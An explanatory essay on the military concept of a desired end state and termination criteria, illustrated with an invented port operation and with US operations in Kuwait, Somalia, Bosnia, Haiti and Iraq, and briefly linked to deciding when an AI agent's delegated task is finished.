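# The desired end state in military planning, and how to tell when a delegated task is done

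## What an end state is in military planning

In military planning, an end state is the set of conditions that must hold for an operation's objectives to count as achieved. Political leaders and commanders are supposed to write it down before they commit a force, and they later use it to judge whether the force can stop. Staff officers in the armed forces of the United States and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) start with how a place should look at the end and work back, step by step, to what a minesweeper or an infantry company has to do in the first week.

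The term "end state" comes from doctrine, the guidance that armed forces publish so that officers who have never met can plan together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe doctrine as official advice and rank the commander's judgment above it on *Joint Doctrine Home*, the public web page for the manuals that all the US services share. A president can send troops somewhere without an end state and not break any rule.

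Anyone who delegates work has to settle when the job is finished and who decides that. People now face this problem with AI agents, which work through long tasks and usually decide for themselves when to stop. Soldiers have been writing definitions of a finished job for several decades.

### The vocabulary

The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines an end state as "the set of required conditions that defines achievement of the commander's objectives". It describes the conditions the force must bring about, without specifying how. Because each commander has objectives, a general and the colonel under her can each have an end state. The department published a newer edition in December 2025, so the current wording may differ.

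The main US planning manual is Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, in its December 2020 edition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff show no successor on their public page, though the full list of publications is behind a login for holders of a military access card. The manual contains a narrower term, the *military end state*, which is the point after which the president no longer needs military force as the main means of pursuing the remaining national objectives. When a force reaches that point, the country that sent it may still have much to achieve, such as establishing an elected government or a working economy. Some soldiers may even stay to support diplomats or police. People often mistakenly take "end state" to mean that the country has achieved everything it wanted, because the everyday sense of the words suggests it.

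An approved end state can still change. US planners assume that national aims can shift during an operation and that the military end state can shift with them. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations*, which took effect in June 2026, likewise requires commanders to keep checking whether the original end state is still valid and attainable. Any change in political objectives means adjusting the plan or writing a new one.

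Objectives come below the end state. Each is a single, specific result, stated without saying how to achieve it. For example, "No armed group controls the coast road" is an objective, but "Patrol the coast road" is an activity, which a force could carry out for ten years without changing who controls the road.

An effect is smaller than an end state and closer to the action. The Department of Defense defines the word in three ways, and the most useful for planning is a change to a condition, a behaviour or a degree of freedom. NATO planners use it for a recognisable physical or behavioural change that results from one or more actions. The word "recognisable" matters because nobody can plan around a change they can't detect.

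A task is an action that someone in authority assigns to a person or unit. It is the only one of these terms that describes the force's own actions rather than the state of the world, so a unit can carry out every task on its list without achieving the intended effect.

US planners deal with that gap through indicators, which are measurable things they treat as signs that a condition holds. Measures of performance track whether the force did the task (how many patrols went out), while measures of effectiveness track whether the situation changed as a result (whether lorry drivers still pay bribes). Performance data is much easier to collect, so it is always tempting to report it in place of effectiveness.

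Termination criteria come last. They are the standards that the president or the secretary of defense must approve, and that the force must meet, before an operation can conclude. They are easy to confuse with the end state, which describes the conditions the operation is meant to produce. Political leaders use the termination criteria to decide whether actual conditions match that description closely enough to end the operation.

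### Planning backwards

Staffs work through these terms in the reverse of the order in which things happen. The *Campaign Planning Primer* (2010), a US staff-college textbook, covers termination first, then the end state, then objectives, then effects. NATO uses a longer chain, which starts with the end state and derives strategic objectives from it. Planners divide these into military objectives and those that diplomacy, information or economic measures must achieve. From the military objectives they derive operational objectives for the commander in the field. Under each operational objective they set decisive conditions, which are circumstances or events that bring an objective materially closer, then effects, and finally actions. A line of operation links several decisive conditions to one objective, and planners put the conditions in sequence along it partly so that they can measure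 progress.

Planners work backwards from the end state because a staff that starts from the forces it has will tend to produce a plan that uses those forces. A staff with bombers, for example, will find targets for them. When planners work backwards, they have to identify which effect each proposed action is for and which objective needs that effect. They can drop any action for which they can't do this.

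In an invented example, a civil war has just ended in a small coastal country, and a multinational force must reopen the only deep-water port. Mines and two sunken freighters block the channel. A militia charges lorries for using the road inland. Both sides in the war claim the customs revenue. The governments sending the force agree on this end state: merchant ships bring food and fuel through the port, lorries carry them inland, and a port authority that both sides accept runs the port under the protection of the national police.

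Working back one step gives five objectives, and working back from each of those gives effects, tasks and indicators. For the road, the objective is that no armed group controls it. Two effects would achieve this: the militia stops halting lorries, and drivers go back to using the route at ordinary rates. The tasks for the first effect are to patrol the road and remove the checkpoints. As indicators, the staff picks the number of illegal tolls that drivers report each week and the price of hauling a tonne of grain to the market town at the far end. The haulage price is the better indicator because drivers will pass on the cost of a toll even if they are too frightened to report it.

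| Objective | Task for the force | Indicator | Who can bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships can reach the berths safely | Sweep the mines, raise the two wrecks | Surveyed depth of the channel; weeks since the last mine | The force alone |
| No armed group controls the port or the road | Patrol, remove checkpoints | Tolls that drivers report; cost of hauling grain inland | The force alone while it stays; after that, the police and the militia's own leaders |
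| The national police guard port and road without foreign troops | Train and equip the police | Weeks for which the police hold the road by themselves | The force together with the interior ministry, which has to pay the police |
| Both parties accept one port authority | Keep the place safe for talks | A signed agreement; customs shares that arrive on schedule | The two parties, with diplomats |
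| Shipping lines serve the port of their own accord | None directly | Scheduled calls without escort or subsidy; insurance premiums | Shipping companies and insurers |

Only the first row is entirely the force's responsibility. It is also the only one the force can confirm with its own instruments, by using a survey ship to measure the channel. By the last row, the force has no task. It can make the port safe and still wait indefinitely for an underwriter in another country to agree that it's safe.

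The second row is harder to judge than it looks. If the tolls stop within a month of the first patrol, the militia may have broken up, or its men may have gone home for the season with their rifles to wait for the foreigners to leave. Both indicators would read the same in either case. NATO planners want the end state to describe a "self-regulating" situation, one that lasts without the alliance's support, but a force can't observe what would happen in its absence while it is still there. The closest it can come to a test is to rehearse the withdrawal by taking the patrols off the road for two months, leaving the police on their own, and watching the price of haulage. Even that is imperfect, since a patient militia can wait two months as well.

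In the example, the military end state is reached once the channel is open and the police can hold the road, because soldiers are then no longer the main means of achieving the rest. The customs dispute needs negotiators, and whether shipping lines use the port depends on money. The force could go home with half the berths empty, and under Joint Publication 5-0 that would be a correct outcome. But if the governments had written the last row into the termination criteria because a busy port is better publicity than a surveyed channel, the departure of several thousand troops would have depended on the price of marine insurance.

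Termination criteria for the port might then be a channel eleven metres deep from the sea to the main berths, and sixty consecutive days in which the police secure the road alone and haulage costs are no more than a fifth above the pre-war rate. Every number here is arguable. A period shorter than sixty days risks leaving too early, while a longer one keeps people in danger for the sake of certainty that nobody will ever fully have. But specific numbers give people something definite to argue about before the operation instead of in the middle of it.

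The end state may also change during the operation. Eight months in, the governments decide that the port must also take in refugees returning by sea. The end state now includes reception camps, registration and much more policing. The old termination criteria no longer fit, so the staff goes back to the top of the chain.

### Other ways for an operation to stop

Reaching the end state is one way for an operation to finish. NATO planners list four circumstances of termination, without claiming the list is complete: the alliance ends the operation for local reasons, the alliance ends it for strategic reasons, the host nation ends it, or it ends through transition, the progressive handover of functions to someone else. For example, a new government in the port's country might tell the foreign forces to leave, whatever the state of the road or the channel.

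A force can also stop because it has reached culmination, which NATO defines as the time and place at which a force can no longer continue an operation under current conditions. An attacker who culminates has to go over to the defence or risk defeat. Planners therefore try to achieve their objectives before their own side culminates, and to make the enemy culminate first. If the minesweepers in the example break down with the channel half clear, the sweeping stops, and an observer who checked only whether ships were still sweeping couldn't tell whether they had finished the job.

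Even an orderly ending takes time. NATO planners treat transition and termination as a process that may continue after the fighting stops, into stabilisation and reconstruction. This process usually requires both acceptable conditions on the ground and terms that the parties accept. Reaching those terms is political work that no commander can complete alone.

### Who sets it

In the United States, the president and the secretary of defense approve the termination criteria. The commander works out the military end state from the national objectives and proposes it to superiors. In delegation terms, the president and secretary are the principal, the party for whom the work is done, and the commander does the work. The commander can report that the conditions are met, but the principal decides whether to believe the report.

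In NATO the equivalent body is the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments decide by consensus. The 2026 doctrine states only that the end state and the strategic objectives are *likely* to come from the directing political body, and that for NATO operations this body is *likely* to be the Council. NATO defines the end state as a "political-strategic statement of conditions" for "an acceptable concluding situation". I suspect the modest word "acceptable" is deliberate, since governments can agree on an outcome they would accept long before they agree on the one they would like.

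Germany and its allies have differed in print over whether each level of command has its own end state or there is only one. When NATO issued its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Land Operations* (2016), Germany attached eleven reservations, which are statements of where a member will depart from a text it otherwise accepts. In the first, Germany says that the term "end state" exists only in the singular, that it means the Council's statement of an acceptable concluding situation for NATO's involvement, and that it is strategic by definition. Germany therefore rejects the idea of an operational end state and declined to implement the term. *Allied Joint Doctrine for Land Operations* itself uses the plural, "desired end states".

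With nested end states, every commander can reach their own while the operation remains unfinished. If the land commander's end state is a road without checkpoints, for example, he can reach it, report success and ask to go home while the port stands empty. On the German reading he has only objectives, and the Council decides whether the operation has finished. The American practice is also useful, because a colonel needs a picture of what finished looks like in her own sector, and US staffs give her one. The *Campaign Planning Primer* includes a step in which planners determine their "own military end states".

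Ten years later, NATO's planning doctrine matches Germany's position on the main point, since the 2026 definition places the end state at the political-strategic level. Germany had also made a smaller objection, that "operational objectives" did not exist in NATO terminology, but the doctrine now includes a paragraph on these objectives and their purpose.

### From Vietnam to the joint manuals

The American concern with endings owes a lot to Vietnam. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed the army generals who had held command there for *The War Managers* (1977). Nearly 70 per cent of those who replied thought the war's objectives had been less than clear. The war also produced the best-known case of an indicator replacing the goal it was meant to track. General William Westmoreland's strategy aimed at a crossover point, at which North Vietnam and the Viet Cong would lose men faster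 than they could replace them, so the command counted enemy dead. The counts were unreliable, and even accurate ones would have measured only attrition, which was meant as a means to a South Vietnam that could stand by itself.

Lebanon brought the subject back. In October 1983 a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American service members, most of them marines, whose mission officers commonly summed up as "presence". It is hard to say when a force has finished being present. Thirteen months later Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's secretary of defense, gave a speech in Washington in which he set out six tests for sending American forces into combat abroad:

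1. The engagement is vital to the national interest of the United States or its allies.
2. The country commits forces wholeheartedly and with a clear intention of winning, or doesn't commit them.
3. It has clearly defined political and military objectives, and knows how its forces can accomplish them.
4. It keeps reassessing the relation between the objectives and the size and type of the force, and adjusts it when necessary.
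5. There is reasonable assurance of support from the public and from Congress.
6. Force is the last resort.

The modern American idea of the end state comes from the third test, although Weinberger spoke of objectives and did not use the term. The fourth is less famous but in some ways more practical. It is based on the idea that the match between aims and forces deteriorates over time, which is also why today's commanders have to keep asking whether the end state is still attainable. George Shultz, the secretary of state, disliked the whole approach. He thought that a government that waited for so much clarity would never use limited force in unclear cases where it might do some good. People still raise that objection, and it is a fair one, because in a fast crisis nobody may know what an acceptable conclusion looks like until the first troops are on the ground.

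In 1986, the Goldwater–Nichols Act made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs responsible for joint doctrine, which provided a way to turn such ideas into shared guidance. Colin Powell, who had been Weinberger's military assistant at the time of the speech, became chairman three years later. In the joint manuals of the 1990s, the end state and the termination of operations became routine planning matters for staffs to settle at the outset. Townsend (2017), in *Joint Publication 5-0, Joint Planning*, counted that year's planning manual as the fifth iteration of joint planning doctrine since 1995 and wrote that the series was originally meant for contingency combat operations. A separate manual on campaign planning did not appear until 2002. An end state suits a contingency, which is expected to end, better than it suits permanent activity, and the standing campaign plans of US regional commands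 use objectives instead.

### The case for having one

The usual first argument for stating an end state is unity of effort, which NATO planners put first among their twelve principles of joint and multinational operations, followed by the definition of objectives. A commander at the port can give orders to soldiers but not to the interior ministry, the aid agencies or the customs service, and NATO planners acknowledge that commanders often have to coordinate civilian capabilities they don't control. People who don't take orders from her can still work from the same description of the result. The description also helps inside the force. Under mission command, commanders state their intent centrally and leave execution to subordinates, so a lieutenant who has lost radio contact can work out what to do next only if she knows what the operation is for. Local people need the description too.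 In the 2016 land doctrine, NATO planners expect undecided groups to support a campaign if they see its objectives and end states as legitimate or as useful to their own agendas, which they can hardly judge without being told what those aims are.

A staff needs a stated end state to judge risk. NATO defines a risk as the effect of uncertainties on objectives, so on that definition there is no risk without objectives. A staff could still count likely casualties, but it couldn't say whether they were too many for the purpose. US staffs also need a stated result to properly apply their tests for a draft plan. For the Department of Defense, a plan is adequate if it can accomplish the assigned mission, feasible if the available resources and time suffice, and acceptable if, among other things, it is worth the cost. A stated end also puts some limit on risk that builds up slowly, when each extra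 month seems to add little and no one ever decides how much to accept in total.

Stating the end state in advance also makes a government easier to hold accountable, because a legislature, a newspaper or a bereaved family can compare the intended conditions with the results. If the government has said only that troops will "support stability", it can present any outcome short of collapse as a success. Weinberger's fifth test also depends on the government stating its aim, since the public can't give informed support to an aim it hasn't heard.

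This last argument is the strongest in principle, but it is also the one leaders can most easily get round in practice. The people an end state would hold to account also write it, so they have an incentive to choose words that many different outcomes would satisfy. That incentive is stronger in an alliance that decides by consensus, because vague wording is often the only wording every government will sign. Leaders can also change the end state later, and may be right to, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether a government lowered its aims because it learned something about the country or because it wanted them to match what it had already achieved. Publishing the end state with a date, and giving reasons for every change, would partly solve these problems by at least letting the people who paid for the operation see which version the force met.

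## Kuwait, Somalia and Bosnia in the 1990s

Three large American military operations of the 1990s ended differently. In Kuwait, American forces stopped once Iraq's army had left, which was the president's main objective. In Somalia, the aim grew until the force had no realistic chance of achieving it, and governments then abandoned it. In Bosnia, the president announced a withdrawal date, but the troops stayed for years after it.

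### Kuwait

On 15 January 1991, five months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush signed the order for war. In the White House's *National Security Directive 54* (1991) he authorised military action for four purposes:

1. the immediate, complete and unconditional withdrawal of all Iraqi forces from Kuwait
2. the restoration of Kuwait's legitimate government
3. the protection of American citizens abroad
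4. the security and stability of the Persian Gulf

The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, points out that he had signed a directive with the same objectives the previous August. Three days after the new order, he also stated the war's aims publicly in the White House's *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the Persian Gulf Conflict* (1991), so readers could compare them with the result.

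The first two purposes are easy to check, because observers can see whether Iraqi troops are still in Kuwait and whether the emir's government has returned from exile. The third has no end point, because Americans abroad always need protecting. The fourth, stability in the Gulf, is difficult to check because judging it means predicting how several governments will behave, and a quiet month may only mean that one of them is rearming. Bush gave no indicator for stability, although he wrote that operations would end "only when I have determined" that the forces had met the listed purposes, including this one.

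The missions for the force came below the purposes. One was to eliminate the Republican Guards, Iraq's best troops, as an effective fighting force. Replacing Iraq's leaders would become an explicit American objective if Iraq used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, supported terrorist attacks on coalition countries or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields.

The ground attack began on 24 February. Three days later, The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported that the United States believed it was on the verge of total victory and that a large tank battle with the Republican Guard was still going on. The programme then presented four opinions on when and how the war should end. That evening, Bush announced that the coalition would suspend offensive operations at midnight Washington time, 100 hours after the ground attack began.

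Retreating Iraqi troops had by then set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, which was one of the triggers for replacing Iraq's leaders. Bush called on Iraqis to overthrow Saddam Hussein but never ordered his own forces to do so. He may well have been right, but the clause that set out the triggers was secret until 1997, so the public couldn't ask him why he had set it aside.

The Republican Guard mission was also incomplete. On 2 March, American helicopters attacked the Guard's Hammurabi Division with missiles. The Los Angeles Times article *One of the Biggest Gulf Battles Came After Cease-Fire* ranks the fight among the largest of the war. The American commander told senators that he and his colleagues still had permission to protect their troops if threatened.

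The next day General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition's forces, met Iraqi generals at Safwan, an airstrip in occupied southern Iraq. The Pentagon later released a transcript, GulfLINK's *Cease-Fire Discussions with Iraqis at Safwan Airfield* (1996). Schwarzkopf opened the meeting by explaining that the soldiers were there to agree conditions for continuing the *suspension* of operations. Their governments, with the United Nations (UN), would put a cease-fire into effect afterwards, although people often describe the Safwan meeting as the end of the war.

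The generals agreed on practical matters, such as Red Cross visits to prisoners, and discussed a line to keep the two armies apart. According to the GulfLINK transcript, Schwarzkopf said he had no authority to move his troops back even an inch, except from the line he was proposing, and swore that the line wouldn't be permanent. He ended by promising that coalition forces would leave Iraqi territory as fast as they could once a cease-fire was signed.

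The generals did not settle what would happen to Iraq's weapons, where the border with Kuwait ran, or what the coalition would do if Saddam attacked his own people. More than 600 people were still missing in 2004, when searchers found the remains of about half of them, according to Kurdistan 24's *'Surrender' at Safwan*.

The most damaging gap concerned helicopters. The Iraqi delegation's leader, Sultan Hashim Ahmad, asked to fly them because the roads and bridges were out. When he asked whether this included armed helicopters, Schwarzkopf replied that his air force would not shoot at any helicopters over parts of Iraq where there were no coalition troops. Mylroie (1992), in *Iraq's Real Coup*, quotes the exchange and speculates, without direct evidence, that Schwarzkopf expected the helicopter crews to overthrow Saddam. It seems at least as likely that Schwarzkopf, whose orders were about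 separating two armies, wasn't thinking about a rebellion.

Iraqi gunships were soon attacking Shia and Kurdish rebels. Later that month Schwarzkopf said his instructions were to take no action against armed helicopters (Los Angeles Times, 1991). On 26 March the White House announced that American forces would not shoot them down. By Mylroie's account, thousands of Kurds were fleeing towards Turkey within two days.

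American officials had assumed that Saddam would not survive his defeat, and when he did, they had no plan for leaving the region. In April the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which set the terms of the formal cease-fire and provided for intrusive weapons inspections. American ships enforced sanctions, and American aircraft patrolled no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq. David Bame, a State Department official giving his own views as a student at the Marine Corps staff college, found in *The Exit Strategy Myth and the End State Reality* (2001) that these operations had no criteria for a military end state and almost no measure of success other than continuing. The patrols could stop if Saddam fell or fully accepted the Security Council's resolutions, but pilots could not bring about either, and the patrols continued until the invasion of 2003.

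The force achieved the two aims it could check within days, then stayed in the region for twelve years because of the third, which it could not check.

### Somalia

By late 1992, civil war and drought had caused a famine in Somalia, and gunmen were looting the food that aid agencies brought in. On 3 December the Security Council authorised "all necessary means" to get relief through. vLex's *Operation Restore Hope* (1993) calls this the first time the UN approved force for such a purpose. The United States, which had offered up to 28,000 troops, led the resulting Unified Task Force (UNITAF).

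UNITAF's terminal condition was a secure environment for relief operations. That is vaguer than a Kuwait free of Iraqi troops, but aid workers could judge it reasonably well by whether their lorries arrived. Some relief officials thought the worst of the famine had passed before the main force landed. Bame suggests that American leaders could have pointed to this, declared success and left the rest to diplomats.

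A UN force was to take over from UNITAF early in 1993. Journalists noticed that the plan had been unclear from the start about what success for UNITAF would mean if Somalia still needed another force afterward.

American officials answered by enlarging the aim. On 17 December, two weeks after the Council's vote, Assistant Secretary of State Herman Cohen told a House committee that the good work could come to nothing without the long process of rebuilding Somalia's civil society and government. In March 1993 the Council wrote a similar ambition into the UN Security Council's *Resolution 814* (1993), which created the successor mission, UNOSOM II. It told the force to disarm the factions and secure the whole country, and asked the secretary-general and the UN's agencies to help Somalis rebuild their police, their economy and their political institutions. The Council changed the task twice more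 in the following eleven months:

| Date | Resolution | What the mission had to bring about |
|---|---|---|
| December 1992 | 794 | Secure conditions for relief operations |
| March 1993 | 814 | Secure conditions throughout Somalia; disarmed factions; working police; regional and national institutions; the return of refugees |
| June 1993 | 837 | All of that, and the arrest and trial of those behind attacks on UN troops |
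| February 1994 | 897 | Disarmament with the factions' cooperation; protected ports and airports; relief; no coercion |

Under Resolution 814, the first mandate ran to 31 October 1993, the Council would hold a formal review by then, and the secretary-general had to report at least every ninety days. But the resolution set no threshold for any of the new aims, so an official could have filed every report on time without knowing how many weapons, police stations or district councils would be enough.

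There was a reason for the March mandate, even if it overreached. UN Peacekeeping, the UN's own account, describes UNOSOM II as completing the task that UNITAF had begun. Food moved safely in early 1993 because thousands of American soldiers were guarding it, and the militias still had their guns. A secure environment that disappears when the troops leave is a poor end state. The Council could have kept the smaller aim and accepted that the result might not last, but it chose a larger one that might have lasted and that depended on Somali warlords agreeing to disarm.

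The force, meanwhile, got weaker. By Bame's figures, Americans made up 85 to 90 per cent of UNITAF but only 15 to 20 per cent of UNOSOM II. The only measurable element Bame could find in the American end state for UNOSOM II was this share of the troops, which was useful to know in Washington but did not measure conditions in Somalia.

UNITAF handed over in May. On 5 June militiamen loyal to Mohammed Farah Aideed, the most powerful warlord in Mogadishu, killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers, and the Council responded by ordering the arrest of those responsible. In September Defense Secretary Les Aspin turned down a request for tanks and armoured vehicles. In October Aideed's men killed 18 American soldiers, and President Bill Clinton announced that US forces would be out by the end of March 1994. Within two months Aideed, whom American troops had been trying to capture, was travelling on American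 aircraft, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Lake Doctrine* complained. The remaining UN troops left in March 1995 without having disarmed the factions, and there was no national government to hand over to.

### Bosnia and the exit strategy

After Somalia, members of Congress wanted to hear how troops would leave before they would support sending them. The usual name for such a plan was an "exit strategy", a term from business. Bame explains that in business it means withdrawing from an unsuitable market and planning the departure so that the firm won't get drawn back in. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms still had no entry for it when he wrote. The Hoover Institution traces the growing demand for exit strategies to both Congress and the Pentagon. It quotes Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, who said in 1996 that the country should know "how and when" its troops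 would leave before it sent them.

Clinton was much clearer about when American troops would leave Bosnia. In December 1995 NATO sent its Implementation Force, IFOR, to carry out the military side of the Dayton agreement, which had ended three and a half years of war. About 20,000 of the troops were American, and Clinton assured the public that they would be out within a year.

IFOR had to separate the armies, maintain the cease-fire and secure the territory that changed hands. Soldiers could complete and check these tasks themselves. Civilians had the slower work of holding elections, returning refugees and rebuilding the country, much of which depended on people who had recently been fighting each other. That work had barely started when IFOR's year ended. NATO formally kept to the one-year limit by closing IFOR in December 1996, but replaced it with a smaller Stabilisation Force, SFOR,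 with a new American withdrawal date of June 1998.

Some people wanted the troops to actually leave by the December deadline. In July 1996 the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Don't Keep U.S. Troops in Bosnia* argued that the deadline could not come too soon, because Dayton had settled nothing and had "merely provided breathing room". The administration's supporters also spoke of breathing room. In a speech that year, published by the American Institute in Taiwan as *Laying the Foundations for a New American Century*, an American official argued that Bosnia needed economic aid to make use of the breathing room the troops were providing. Both sides agreed on what the force had achieved, but the deadline did not help them decide whether that was enough.

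The best argument for a deadline is that a Bosnian politician who believes NATO will stay forever has little reason to compromise. Lake (1996), in *Defining Missions, Setting Deadlines*, defended firm dates for peacekeeping after civil wars, though he accepted open-ended commitments where American troops deter an attack from outside, as in Korea. Aviation Week's *Leaving Is Hard to Do* quotes his argument that the United States should provide security "on loan, and not for keeps", since the recipients would otherwise avoid their own responsibilities.

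A date also limits how much effort a government commits. The administration was willing to use force for interests that were important but not vital, which the Weinberger tests would have ruled out. A government in that position might reasonably decide that a problem is worth one year of effort, whatever the result, and setting a date would then make sense. Developers limit an AI agent's steps and spending for much the same reason.

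However, people on the ground also respond to a withdrawal date. When members of Congress asked for a date for leaving Haiti in 1994, Clinton's defence secretary, William Perry, and his top general, John Shalikashvili, answered that a fixed one would take away the commander's freedom to adjust, would affect the behaviour of both friends and opponents, and could make the troops less safe. The same objection applies to Bosnia. Lake wanted the date to give moderates an incentive, but it gave everyone else one too, and a leader who planned to restart the war needed only to wait until the troops had gone.

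Deadlines also change how staffs plan. By May 1997 Perry's successor, William Cohen, was insisting on a June 1998 departure, and an official complained to the Carnegie Endowment (1997) that they were "working backwards from the departure date". Planners who start from a date instead of an end state tend to choose whatever they can finish by then, and to drop slow jobs such as training an honest police force, even when the peace depends on them.

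In December 1997 Clinton gave up the June date and did not set another. He said the troops would stay "until the job is done", but he hadn't said what the job was, so the deadline was gone and the end state was still undefined. An opinion article in Chronicles noted that if the job was a stable, integrated Bosnia, the troops would be there indefinitely, while if it was keeping the factions apart, the administration should stop talking about reintegration. American soldiers were still there in 2001, when *The Lesser Evil* in The National Interest included the charge that Clinton "mistook an exit date for an exit strategy". SFOR handed over to a European Union force in December 2004, nine years into what was meant to be a one-year commitment. In 2005 a writer in The Foreign Service Journal described the exit strategy as a chapter that was still being written.

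Anyone can check whether a deadline has passed. A deadline also limits what a government has promised, and it forces a public decision when it arrives, because the president has to either bring the troops home or explain why not. Clinton faced this decision twice, and might not have faced it without the dates. But reaching the date is not evidence that the peace will hold, and a date does not guarantee departure if the person who set it can move it. The United States and Iraq later put a date, the end of 2011, in a treaty-like agreement, which made it harder to move.

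A deadline works better alongside a condition for completion. In August 1982 American marines landed in Beirut as part of a multinational force to oversee the evacuation of Palestinian fighters. The Pentagon, wary of vaguer plans elsewhere in Washington, had obtained a 30-day limit. The force finished 11 days early, and the marines left because the fighters had gone. If the evacuation had stalled, the limit would have forced a decision about whether to continue.

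Some critics would drop the idea of an exit strategy. Gideon Rose argued in 1998 that the term lumps together several issues that are better handled separately. In Bosnia it covered at least what would count as success, when the troops would leave, and what NATO would do if the peace failed. Clinton addressed only when the troops would leave, yet could still claim to have an exit strategy. David Kampf later went further and argued that planning an exit before withdrawal is close distracts from the operation. A reply in War on the Rocks objected that Kampf judges an intervention by its initial objectives without asking whether they last. The reply is right about Kampf, but it doesn't refute Rose, because planners can address all three questions early and still treat them separately.

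### A study of four interventions

Bame also preferred end states to exit strategies, and he claimed more for them than most writers did. He argued that a clear military end state helps soldiers to stop and can also improve the political and diplomatic aims it serves, because soldiers have to name concrete results, which exposes political goals too vague for an army to carry out. He compared four American interventions, counting Iraq in 1990–91 and Haiti in 1994–96 as successes, and Lebanon in 1982–84 and Somalia in 1992–94 as failures.

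Lebanon fits the claim well. The marines who had left Beirut in September 1982 went back less than three weeks later, after the assassination of Lebanon's president and a massacre of Palestinians. This time, over the objections of Weinberger and the Joint Chiefs, they had no time limit and no specific end state. In Washington the aim changed from general stability to getting Syrian forces out, and then to preventing a Soviet takeover. The marines' mission remained "presence", even after the truck bombing. As they withdrew in February 1984, Reagan in effect defined the end state after the fact, declaring that their mission had been to prevent a war between Syria and Israel and that they had accomplished it.

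In Haiti, the planners defined the end states before the operation began. The aim was to restore the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, whom the army had overthrown. The planners prepared one plan for an invasion and another for an unopposed landing. Under both, the force was to secure the main facilities, then make the country stable enough within six months to hand over to a UN mission. When the military rulers agreed at the last moment to step aside, the force changed how it landed but could keep the same end states.

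The comparison between Haiti and Somalia is less convincing. Both missions handed over to the UN, but Bame treats the Somalia handover as part of a failure and attributes the difference to preparation. On the day American troops landed in Somalia, a Pentagon official told Congress that the details of the transfer were not yet worked out, whereas planners for Haiti had been working on them before anyone landed. That preparation surely helped, but Haiti's generals gave way while Aideed fought. With only four cases, chosen after the results were known, it is hard to tell whether a mission succeeded because of good planning or because its opponent was weak.

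Bame also counts it as an advantage that the United States could attribute any later trouble in Haiti to Aristide or the UN. He ends by noting, with a quotation from *Time*, that leaders can define end states so minimally that it's easy to meet them and go home. If a government does this, reaching the end state is weak evidence that the operation did any good.

Bame considers Kuwait in many ways his best example, which makes it the harder test, and his claim holds up in part. Bush kept to his limited aims when critics said the army should have gone on to Baghdad. The American ambassador to Kuwait asked for a strong military presence after the war to encourage democracy. That presence could have turned into another Beirut, but Washington did not take up the idea. It is easier to refuse an extra aim when a written list leaves it out.

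But Bush, not the military planners, had set the four purposes in August 1990, long before the ground offensive was ready. In Bame's own account, consistent political aims produced a specific military end state, which is the reverse of his thesis. Planning made a clear aim easier to carry out, but the planners added very little to the fourth purpose, which was vague and had the most room for refinement. Nobody worked out what a stable Gulf would require if Saddam stayed in power, or told Schwarzkopf what to say about helicopters. Bame concedes that soldiers and politicians had discussed the cease-fire terms less specifically than the rest, and that major problems followed.

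## Iraq, 2003 to 2011

The air patrols that followed the Kuwait war ended in March 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove Saddam Hussein. Baghdad fell within three weeks, but American troops stayed until December 2011. Two presidents restated the aim of the war several times before the withdrawal. The troops left because an agreement with the Iraqi government set a date for them to leave, and American forces returned less than three years later.

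### The goals of the invasion

American leaders wanted Saddam gone, his presumed weapons of mass destruction eliminated and Iraq's links to terrorists cut. They also wanted Iraq to become a state that "adheres to the rule of law and respects fundamental human rights" and "encourages the building of democratic institutions", according to pre-war goals quoted in *Final Preparations for War and its Aftermath*, a set of notes to *War and Decision*, the memoir of Douglas Feith, then the Pentagon's head of policy. Planners on the Joint Staff and at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, copied the goals into their own documents as strategic guidance, so the political aims were in the war plan from the start.

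An army can overthrow a government by itself, and by mid-April 2003 it was clear in Baghdad that the invading force had done so. The force could also search for weapons, but Iraq had no stockpiles, so that condition was already met on the day of the invasion. American inspectors did not report this until the autumn of 2004. Removing Saddam ended whatever help his government gave to terrorists, but it also opened the country to new terrorists, and the force could never be sure it had kept them out.

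The other goals depended on Iraqis. Soldiers can guard a courthouse, but judges have to apply the law, and politicians have to obey verdicts they dislike. The goal of encouraging democratic institutions also describes an activity rather than a result.

### Phase IV

CENTCOM's war plan had four phases. In the first three, the force would assemble, wear down Iraq's defences and defeat its army. Phase IV covered everything after the fighting, including nearly all the political goals. In briefing slides from August 2002, the planners gave its length as both "unknown" and "months". The National Security Archive (2007), which obtained the slides through a freedom-of-information request, points out that the planners still assumed all but 5,000 American troops would leave within 45 months of the invasion, by December 2006.

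Gulf News' *US planned 2006 Iraq exit* describes a slide showing the US force shrinking steadily from 270,000 as Iraq moved from stabilisation to recovery to transition. By the end of these phases, the planners expected Iraq to have a broadly representative government and an army that kept the peace, according to a New York Times report quoted in Truthdig's *Prewar Slide Show Exposes Iraq Fantasy*. The United States still had about 140,000 troops in Iraq in December 2006, according to Salon's *The Pentagon plan for Iraq* (2007).

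The slide's title called the force "notional", and the staff revised the plan before the invasion, so it would be unfair to treat 5,000 as a promise. The bigger problem is that the slide works forwards from a large invasion force, which shrinks on the assumption that conditions will improve. A staff that plans backwards from the rule of law soon has to work out who will stop looters in Baghdad if the police go home, and how many soldiers that will take.

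In *Shaping the Plan for Operation Iraqi Freedom*, a history of CENTCOM's planning, Gregory Hooker (2005) finds that preparation for the post-war period was ineffective, partly because senior policymakers held competing assumptions about it. If, for example, one official expected to hand over to Iraqi leaders within weeks and another expected a long occupation, both could approve the same end state, and the staff still wouldn't know how many military police to send.

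### The declaration of May 2003

On 1 May 2003 President George W. Bush announced from an aircraft carrier off California that major combat operations in Iraq had ended. This was a reasonable claim about Phase III, because Iraq's army had stopped fighting as an organized force. Bush did not claim to have reached the end state. He said that parts of Iraq were still dangerous, that the move from dictatorship to democracy would take time, and that the coalition would stay until its work was done. Clinton had said much the same about Bosnia in 1997, and Bush was no more specific about what the work was.

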